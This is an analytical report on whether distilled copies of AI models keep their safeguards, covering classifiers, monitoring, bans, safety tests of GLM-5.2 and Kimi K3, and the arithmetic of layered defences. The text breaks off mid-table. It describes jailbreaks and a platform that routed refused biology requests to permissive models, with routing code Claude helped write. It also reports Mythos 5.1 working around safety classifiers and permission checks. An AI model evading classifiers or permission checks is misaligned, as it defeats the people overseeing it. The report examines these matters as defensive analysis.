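A copy that inherited the model's refusals perfectly but had no classifiers would let through 86% of the disguised requests that Sharma and colleagues used. The original, with its classifiers, let through less than 5%, so the classifiers stopped at least 94% of the requests that got past the model.

The loss would be much smaller for plain requests. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 without its system prompt or classifiers showed that trained refusals handle these well. Newer models may also refuse more disguised requests than the model Sharma and colleagues tested. The copy mainly loses protection against people who are willing to work to get an answer.

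Those people also get worse answers when they attack the original. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks on the older classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Someone who uses the copy doesn't have to get around a classifier, so they can ask directly and get its best answers, unless it refuses.

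Classifiers can limit misuse when the alternatives are weak, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the US who was using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Because classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study planning. An unguarded copy of a stronger model would have given the researcher a more capable alternative.

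A copy without the classifiers also avoids their false alarms. In its help pages, Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers block so many legitimate questions. A drug designer might prefer a somewhat weaker copy that answers all of them. The lack of classifiers could therefore attract honest customers as well as dishonest ones, which gives the copy's developer a commercial reason not to add them.

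### Does a blocked answer leave the copy ignorant?

A blocked answer leaves a gap in the training data, which might keep the student from learning a dangerous skill. The best evidence that this can hinder a copier is Anthropic's account of Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from leading American models. Its researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into practice challenges and recorded how other models solved them.

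According to Anthropic, Zhipu first targeted Fable but gave up after the cyber safeguards degraded its attempts. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker." They recorded solutions from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

Anthropic doesn't say how much Zhipu collected from Fable before giving up, and it doesn't quantify "degraded". It also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. Still, its account fits the mechanism, and Zhipu presumably changed its plans because the gap was large enough to matter.

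But the gap in Fable's answers does not mean that GLM 5.3 has one. If a copier can choose among several teachers, the least guarded one that is good enough largely determines what the student can learn about a subject. Classifiers on the best model then lower the quality of the student's training data by however much worse the next available teacher is.

The size of a gap also changes over time. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards affected science questions far more than their low average rate suggests. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they lowered Fable 5's GPQA Diamond score from 93.18% to 55.56%. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Someone who recorded the same biology questions before and after the update would have got many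 more of Fable's own answers the second time. Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

If a copier accepts answers from the weaker model that takes over, it fills the gap with worse answers. On the Agents' Last Exam test, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much quality a copier loses.

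According to Anthropic's developer guide, if a developer has turned on automatic fallback, a block also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. One request flagged for hacking can therefore cause the weaker model to answer the ordinary coding questions that follow. If the block comes while Fable is streaming an answer, the weaker model continues from Fable's partial text, so the recorded answer contains text from both models.

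There is a strong argument that none of this protects much. The report that describes Zhipu's retreat also includes Anthropic's finding that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities from exchanges mostly about other things. The report gives no figures, but its explanation is that general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task, so a copier who captures that reasoning improves the student model across those tasks.

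The explanation is plausible for hacking. Breaking into a computer takes many ordinary skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding out why a program crashed and keeping track of a long task. Anthropic's list of harmless uses that Fable should allow includes debugging, fixing known vulnerabilities and analyzing how malware works. A copier can collect outputs from all of these uses without making the requests that the classifiers are meant to block.

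Some invented numbers show how both of Anthropic's claims could be true. Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, eight of which need general skill and two of which need specialist skill. Before the copying, the student succeeds at each general step with probability 0.8 and at each specialist step with probability 0.5. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability

0.8⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 0.04

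Now it trains on the original's harmless answers, and its success at the general steps rises to 0.95. The specialist steps stay where they were because the classifier blocked every answer about them. The student now completes the task with probability

0.95⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 0.17

which is four times as high as before. Without the classifier, the copier would also have collected specialist answers. If those had raised the specialist steps to 0.8, the result would be

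0.95⁸ × 0.8² ≈ 0.42

In this example, the gap makes the copy much less dangerous than it could have been, but still much more dangerous than the original student. The gap would have a greater effect if the task depended mostly on specialist knowledge that the student could not get elsewhere, and almost no effect if the student had already learned it in earlier training.

A blocked answer leaves a gap in the copy's training data, but the gap doesn't train the copy to refuse. The copy's developer can also fill it later with another teacher model, public data or practice on automatically checked tasks. Blocking therefore gives partial and probably temporary protection, which is strongest for specialist skills that the copy could learn from few other sources.

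### What a monitor can see

Some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. Anthropic describes a company in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that told users everyone they met was human. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it. In another case, a buyer for Russian government and defence customers asked for supplier lists and price quotes, and each request seemed ordinary.

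Classifiers also let some worrying work through by design. Anthropic's biology classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and it mostly did not interfere with two researchers who were redesigning toxins and venoms, work that can lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier on its own can't separate these uses, because the user's intent isn't in the text. The company wants developers to check who the user is and keep enough records to notice a pattern.

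Anthropic already adjusts its safeguards to the user by offering Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. Copying the model does not copy this vetting, so the copy handles a request the same way whoever sends it, unless someone builds a new access system around it.

A copier who got hold of a vetted account would also get answers with fewer gaps. Anthropic reports that it has not seen attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

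Monitoring can also catch the model's own misbehaviour. While testing Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task. These and a few similar incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A copy might pick up a similar habit, as the students in earlier experiments picked up a tendency to delete files. Without a monitor, its developer could easily miss it.

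The records that make this possible also create a privacy risk for customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns them that information collected for safety monitoring could now become visible to the government. A company with confidential data may therefore prefer a copy it can run privately, even if it has no intention of misusing it.

### A blocked grant application

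One of the biology cases in Anthropic's report shows how classifiers, monitors and bans work together over several weeks. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can help with vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

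The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, which might have been enough if the request had come from a single user. But Anthropic investigated and traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access. Some of the platform's customers disliked being blocked, so its developer had also built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

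Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks behind it, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the platform was being developed through new accounts under new identities, and its users were still reaching Claude through other providers.

By watching this second phase, Anthropic learned that the developer had changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and had written a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research had also advanced, and Claude had helped edit the write-ups. Anthropic is still banning accounts in the cluster as it finds them, and is using what it learned to improve detection.

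The loop did not stop the research or keep the operator out, so monitoring can't be relied on to block harm. The operator did lose time and accounts, and other companies and governments got a warning. The loop also led to new safeguards, though Anthropic doesn't say how well they work. Bans had the same limit in Alibaba's copying campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

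A copier's records would have contained none of this except an empty response to the blocked request. The investigation compared many accounts using information that never appeared in any answer, and the warnings went to other companies and to governments. A student model could learn to write "I have reported this request", but it would have no records to search, no accounts to close and no one to report to.

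### Repairs after copying

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to repair it later that month. Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

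Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic maintains that the original problem was minor, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

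Anthropic made this repair outside the model's weights, so a copy made after July would lack it just as an earlier copy would, except for a few more gaps in the data. Anthropic could also take the original model offline while it worked on the problem, which nobody can do with weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Developers also depend on reports to repair safeguards. Anthropic now runs a programme where security researchers can submit attacks on Fable's cyber safeguards, and it plans to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. If someone discovers an attack on the copy, the report has to reach the copy's developer, who may have no such programme. A flaw that both systems share could remain in the copy long after the original's developer has fixed it, and attackers might learn where to look from the announcement of the fix.

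### Three ways to run a copy

Whoever runs the copy can replace the lost classifiers and monitors with new ones. The main ways to run a copy are for its developer to host it, for another company to host it, and for users to run downloaded weights themselves.

| | Developer's own service | Third-party host | User with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Whatever the copy has | Whatever the copy has, unless the host changes the model | The user can remove them |
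| Classifiers | Present if the developer builds them | Present if the host adds them | None unless the user adds them |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible for all use of the service | Possible, but a banned user can try another host | None by an outsider |
| Repairs | The developer can update the service for everyone | Wait until the host installs them | Old weights keep working |

The copy's developer can come closest to the original's protections on its own service. DeepSeek's external risk controls, for example, roughly halved R1's rate of unsafe responses in the company's own tests. A developer who copied the original's abilities can also study how the copy fails, retrain it and adjust its classifiers to match. But the new layers only protect against misuse that goes through that service, and their quality depends on the developer, not on how good the original's were.

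A third-party host also sees the requests and answers, so it could run classifiers and keep records, but it may have less reason to. Hosts that offer the same open-weight model compete on price, speed and convenience, and each extra refusal gives a customer a reason to leave. The platform in the chikungunya case went further and sent the forbidden questions to whichever model would answer them. A host also sees only its own traffic, so someone who splits a project between several hosts may not look suspicious to any of them.

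When users run downloaded weights on their own computers, the user is also the operator. A careful hospital might add strict filters, but someone who wants to misuse the model can leave them out. The developer has no account to ban and usually won't know about the misuse.

These differences affect how to read safety tests. When CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test Z.ai's service or any other host, and it cautions that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Z.ai's service could refuse more requests than the downloaded model does, so results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

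Once a developer has released the weights, the user can choose among all three options. Someone banned from the developer's service can move to a host or to a private machine. The size of large models limits that choice somewhat. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors that few individuals own, so most people who wanted to run it privately would have to rent the hardware. A company that only rents out hardware normally does not see the requests.

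## How do models said to be distilled perform in safety tests?

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are open-weight models from companies that US agencies accuse of copying American systems on a large scale. Government institutes tested both models in July 2026. If the models are copies trained mainly on coding and reasoning, the laboratory experiments suggest they will refuse unevenly and do worst in long tasks.

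### GLM-5.2

CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty single-message requests for help with hacking. Each had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have honest uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then added a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, choosing the most effective of 30 for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

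GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on ten tasks from ExploitBench, where it never refused. In this test, a model works as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The flaws are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model can send up to 300 messages per task, and CAISI counted how many it sent before it refused or a safeguard stopped it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it's enough to show that GLM-5.2 doesn't refuse most tasks of this kind. A model that refuses a quarter of them would still get through all ten without refusing about 6% of the time.

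This looks like the predicted pattern, in which a copy handles single questions fairly well but fails in multi-step work. But the two tests also differ in that the ExploitBench tasks don't state a harmful purpose, and CAISI bases its explanation on this difference. It concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive hacking when nothing in the request is overtly malicious. Testers could separate the two explanations by giving the model a long task with an openly criminal purpose.

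GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded only compliance and detail, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one.

The US models had their classifiers on and GLM-5.2 had none, so this comparison fairly shows what a user can get from each, but not whether GLM-5.2's trained refusals are any worse. A US model without its classifiers might have answered many of the same questions. Sharma and colleagues' unguarded Claude, for instance, refused few disguised requests about chemical weapons. CAISI ran versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, and could have measured how much of the gap came from the weights by asking them the same biology questions.

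### Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

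The institutes also measured K3's skill at this work. The table shows their figures, plus the US average on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's count of full exploits, which come from The Decoder's news report on the assessment, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that could run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
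| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 gives the model's ExploitBench score as 21.4% rather than 24%, so differences of two or three points on this test mean little.

The network attack targets a simulated company with about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

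The table compares only abilities, because the US models ran with their system-level safeguards off. The assessment gives no refusal rate for any US model, so K3's compliance can't be compared with theirs.

K3 has safeguards. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model in two ways, using a standard set of harmful prompts mixed with harmless ones that look suspicious. On another company's servers, with no filter in front of it, K3 refused 86.5% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. Through Moonshot's own service, 98% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones were refused. Agarwal attributes these higher rates to Moonshot's filter, because most of the harmless prompts came back with an empty response.

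We should treat these numbers cautiously. K3's written reasoning was on in Moonshot's service and off on the other servers, so the filter was not the only difference. The audit's appendix also gives different figures for the same test. The empty responses are harder to explain without a filter. If Agarwal is right about them, Moonshot built a system-level safeguard that blocks many harmless requests, and anyone who runs the downloaded weights doesn't have it.

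### Did missing answers hold back K3's hacking?

K3 does well on general tests but poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. The Decoder suggests that copying may explain this. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's classifiers blocked those about advanced hacking, K3 would have had few examples of that skill to learn from.

The explanation is plausible, but others fit the same scores. Building a complete exploit is among the hardest tasks in these tests, so any model behind the leaders may fail there first, whether or not its developer copied anything. Moonshot may also never have asked for answers about building exploits. The NSA, CISA and FBI list software engineering and mathematics among the skills it targeted, along with material for later stages of training, but they don't list hacking. If Moonshot never asked, the gap would come from its choice of questions,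 and the classifiers would have had nothing to block.

GLM-5.2's results point slightly the other way. CAISI puts models and tasks on a common scale, on which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a higher θ raises its chances on every task. By this method, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, GPT-5.2 was six months old and Claude Opus 4.6 was four months old. If blocked answers had held back GLM-5.2's hacking, we would expect it to be further behind in hacking than in overall ability. The two-month difference proves little, because CAISI fitted the two scales separately and matched GLM-5.2 to whichever US models were closest, but it gives no sign that hacking lagged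 further.

If Z.ai's models did have a gap, it closed quickly. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which has accused Z.ai of giving up on Fable and then collecting hacking solutions for GLM-5.3 from less guarded models.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks, depending on the test, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. GLM-5.2 did much better on blatant requests, but those results came from different tests and testers, and Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor. As in CAISI's comparison, Claude had its external protections in place, so we can't use this result to compare the two sets of weights.

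### Are these models copies?

The NSA, CISA and FBI assert that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, had made a similar accusation in July. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to Kratsios's accusation by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS," since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

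The joke has a point, because two weeks is very little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. But Fable 5 was also public for three days in June, before Anthropic suspended it, and Moonshot could have added Fable's answers in the last stage of training without building the whole model in two weeks. It could also have used older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been copying since before February.

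It is unclear whether Anthropic's own report supports the Fable claim. Its overview says none of the misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, "with the exception of one illicit distillation case." The report also describes Zhipu's attempts on Fable. If those attempts are the one exception, Anthropic had not established by September that Moonshot's campaign involved Fable. But Anthropic may be counting differently, for example by leaving out attempts that the copier abandoned.

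The agencies' advisory also gets dates wrong. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both too late for that period and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may still have copied other models on the list, or used these two for later versions of V3, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what.

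The evidence that GLM-5.2 in particular is a copy is even weaker. Anthropic's figure for Zhipu covers 17 days in June and July 2026. If those days were consecutive, the campaign started on 15 June at the earliest, one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so it can't have contributed much to that model. But the agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and some of those may date from before GLM-5.2's release.

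Chinese officials reject the accusations altogether. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, says that they "lack any actual evidence" and, like Xian, points to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It also says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, and accuses Washington of a double standard. In September a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the advisory's claims unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story. Neither ministry's reply addresses the claim about safeguards. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporter.

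Some AI researchers outside China also objected. In posts that Shen quotes, they called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output is not under copyright. The copyright argument doesn't address whether Moonshot trained on that output.

American companies also have a commercial reason to warn that Chinese models are dangerous, because they are losing customers to those models, which some buyers see as cheaper and more efficient. China's Ministry of Commerce makes a similar criticism when it accuses Washington of turning technology trade into a political instrument, though the ministry has Chinese companies to protect. Fortune (2026) suggested that Anthropic's February complaint was inconsistent with the company's own history. Authors had accused Anthropic of downloading pirated books in bulk to train its models, and it settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion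 in September 2025.

Anthropic's motive to exaggerate doesn't make the claim false, and Anthropic didn't produce the results for GLM-5.2 and K3. CAISI is part of a government that makes the same accusations, but it shared the work on K3 with the British institute.

### Lost in copying, or never built?

Copying could have weakened the safeguards in two ways. According to Anthropic, the early campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, so the copiers' data would be full of long technical tasks that Claude completed. In laboratory experiments, student models lost some of their refusals after training on harmless answers. A model trained the same way on a much larger scale might well keep refusing blatant requests but stop refusing during long technical work, where nearly all its new examples show the task being completed. GLM-5.2 behaves this way. Copies would also lack the classifiers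 that the American originals rely on for hacking and biology, the two areas where testers found the Chinese models weak.

The alternative is that the developers never built strong safeguards. They can evidently train a model to hold back when they want to. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects. Z.ai had probably also put some effort into protecting GLM-5.2 against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that the model reads. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the US ones.

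A developer with these skills could presumably train its model to refuse exploit development as well. It may prefer not to, because security professionals also develop exploits to defend their own systems and will pay for a model that helps. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2, which suggests safeguards were not a selling point. Z.ai also released the weights, knowing it could not make users run a classifier.

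The second account is much more convincing for classifiers and monitors, because a Chinese company that had never seen an answer from Claude would still have to build its own. Laboratory evidence supports the first account for trained refusals, but there is no such evidence from these models. Copying may even have helped, since GLM-5.2 could have learned some of its refusals of blatant requests from Claude.

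Copying can also reduce safety without removing any safeguard. The agencies say that it shortens development, and a company that acquires an ability sooner has less time to prepare for its misuse. Like the other two explanations, this would leave a capable model with weak protections. By October, Anthropic was writing that distilled models have been "released without proportionally robust safeguards," which fits all three explanations.

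### A comparison that could settle it

Tests of finished models can't separate these explanations. Every Chinese model in CAISI's safeguard tests came from a company that the US agencies accuse of copying, so the results don't show how a similar model would behave if its developer had copied nothing. Adding an open-weight model from a developer that nobody accuses of copying, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, would help a little, but it would differ from GLM-5.2 in size, training data and purpose, and any of these could affect its refusals.

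A better experiment would start from the student as it was just before the copying. Researchers would train one version on the original's answers and another on answers to the same prompts from a different source, such as human writers, keeping the amount of training equal. Let c be the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Then

c_copy − c_start = (c_other − c_start) + (c_copy − c_other)

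The first bracket is the damage any further training would have done, and the second is the damage specifically from the original model's answers. Rath's experiment on refusals to guess about strangers worked this way, but it used only small models and a harmless kind of refusal.

An example with invented numbers shows why the starting point matters. Suppose outside testers find that a copy complies with 60% of harmful requests.

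| Version of the student | If copying weakened its refusals | If it never had strong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 20% | 60% |
| After training on answers from another source | 30% | 60% |
| After training on the original's answers | 60% | 60% |

In the middle column, compliance rises by 40 points, 10 from further training and 30 from the original's text. In the last column, copying has no effect. The testers see only the bottom row, which is the same in both columns.

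The researchers should train another version on the original's answers with the refusals left in, in case the copier deleted them. They should also test the original with its classifiers off. If it then complies with 55% of the requests, a copy that complies with 60% has lost very little that it could have inherited.

Finally, they should give every version the safety training that the developer normally does before release. If all the versions then refuse equally often, this training easily repairs any damage from copying, and weak refusals in the released model would come from the developer's decision to do less of it. If the copied version still refuses less often than the others, the copying did lasting damage.

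The tests would also have to be larger than CAISI's 30 hacking requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% compliance, researchers would need roughly 350 independent prompts for each version. The tests should include long agentic tasks as well as single questions, because GLM-5.2 stopped refusing in the long tasks.

Only the accused companies have the weights of their models from before the alleged copying, and they have little reason to run an experiment that would require them to admit to the copying. Anthropic or OpenAI could still study the general question without them by training a student model on the text answers of one of its own models, as an outside copier would, and publishing the refusal rates at each stage.

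## When do layers of defence multiply, and when do they fail together?

A copy lacks the original system's classifiers and monitors. How much protection it loses depends on whether those layers would have caught the harmful requests that the trained refusal misses. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of harmful requests will together stop 99% if their failures are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same requests. Safety researchers had already studied this problem in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and James Reason's Swiss-cheese model is their best-known description of it.

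### Slices with holes

Reason was a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzée and Le Coze, 2020) describes how the model took shape in several steps over ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, compares each defence in a high-technology system to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. The many defences include engineered ones, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, as well as people, such as surgeons and pilots, and procedures. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. People get hurt when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

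Reason gives two causes for the holes. *Active failures* are mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, usually with short-lived effects. At Chernobyl, the operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. *Latent conditions* come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers. They can push workers into errors, for example through understaffing, or leave a lasting hole, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. A latent condition can lie dormant for years before an active failure exposes it. The exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but people can find and fix a latent condition before anyone is hurt.

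Reason wrote about human organisations, but AI safeguards have both kinds of hole. When a model refuses a request seven times and answers it the eighth, the hole is brief and hard to predict, rather like an active failure. In Anthropic's early classifier test, the system kept sending text after the classifier had flagged an answer. That fault was a latent condition, as is a gap in the written policy a developer uses to train its safeguards.

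### The arithmetic

If two layers fail independently, the chance that a harmful request passes both is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% let through 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, though, the second rate has to be conditional on the first failure:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the first layer misses 10% of harmful requests and the second misses 60% of those, together they let through 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. Adding a third layer multiplies this by the share it misses of the requests that got past the first two.

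| Outcome for 1,000 harmful requests | Independent layers | Overlapping layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers miss | 10 | 60 |
| Only the first misses | 90 | 40 |
| Only the second misses | 90 | 40 |
| Both catch | 810 | 860 |

Each layer misses 100 requests in both columns, so a developer who tests the layers separately can't tell which column describes the system. A copy that loses the second layer lets 100 requests through, up from 10 if the layers were independent and 60 if they overlapped.

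Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship with a correlation. If the layers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

When the layers' misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the joint miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. For two layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a joint miss rate of 6% means a correlation of about 0.56.

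Layers can overlap this much without sharing any part, simply because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are disguised, and each layer misses 2.5% of the plain ones and 77% of the disguised ones. Within each group, the layers fail independently. Each layer misses about 10% overall, but together they miss

0.9 × 0.025² + 0.1 × 0.77² ≈ 0.06

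Nearly all of that 6% comes from the disguised requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the association between real safeguards comes from this kind of difficulty. Their estimate was 71% on one open-weight model and 34% on another that refused far more readily.

### Common causes

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one weakness defeats several layers at once. Their standard way to allow for it is the beta factor. As Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it, β is the probability that the cause of one unit's failure takes out the others too. In the simplest version, a unit with failure probability p fails from a shared cause with probability βp and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)p. Two identical units then both fail with probability of about

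βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two backup pumps each fail one time in a hundred and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 to the probability that both fail, and separate causes contribute about 0.00008. The total is roughly 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 that the product rule gives, even though only one in ten of each pump's failures comes from the shared cause. A third pump would barely help because the shared 0.001 would remain, so adding copies of the same safeguard soon stops adding much protection.

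In layer-of-protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, engineers estimate how often an accident will happen. They take the frequency of an initial problem, such as a tank starting to overfill, and multiply it by the miss rate of each layer that could prevent the accident. They may count a layer only if it can stop the accident by itself, depends neither on whatever caused the problem nor on another layer in the calculation, and can be checked. If the tank overfills because a level sensor has stuck, an alarm that reads the same sensor doesn't count.

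Many AI safeguards would have trouble passing this test. The system prompt and the trained refusal wouldn't count as separate layers, because the system prompt works only through the same model. A probe reads the main model's activations, so a request that misleads the model may also mislead the probe. A classifier built on a separate model has a better claim to independence, but if its developer trained both models from the same written policy, and that policy omits a dangerous technique, neither has learned to stop it. The account check uses different information, though one false identity might both open an account and persuade the model that a request comes from a professional. All of these layers may still be worth having, but multiplying their miss rates isn't justified until someone has measured how often they miss the same requests.

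To stop an attack, a layer must also receive the text that contains it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give an example with invented rates. When the user types a harmful instruction, the model misses 40%, the input classifier 30% and the output classifier 50%, so 6% get through if the layers fail independently. When the instruction is hidden in a document that the model looks up, the input classifier never receives it. The model alone lets 80% of these through, and adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%. Darapaneni and colleagues add that classifiers can fail on the same language. If neither the input nor the output classifier can process Telugu in Latin script, miss rates from English tests don't apply to users who write that way.

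### More layers, or different ones?

The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the Swiss-cheese model to argue for layering imperfect safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, agree but argue that the benefit of layering depends on how much the safeguards' failures overlap. They imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so they protect no better than one.

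Dung and Mai then compare seven methods for making AI systems share human goals, checking each against seven conditions that might defeat it, such as a sudden jump in AI ability or a model that only pretends to have the right goals. The three methods that are easiest to adopt are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. In the table, these three have the same weaknesses, except that training on human ratings is safe from collusion between AI systems.

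Dung and Mai call this comparison exploratory, and it is a careful guess rather than a measurement. They give no probabilities, so two methods that share a weakness in this comparison might still rarely fail together. The text and the table also disagree in places. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, while the text describes it as possibly prone to both. The comparison also leaves out monitoring, though Dung and Mai think such safeguards are promising additions because they work so differently from the seven methods.

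Their practical advice is that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different conditions. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of cases. If the second layer also misses 10% of all cases, but misses 60% of those the first layer missed, the combined miss rate is 6%. If the second layer instead misses 30% of all cases, independently of the first, the combined rate is 3%.

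Yang found much the same when testing real safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. Some of these safeguards were language models acting as judges, and one was a list of 174 text patterns. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

| Pair of safeguards | Miss rates alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
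|---|---|---|---|
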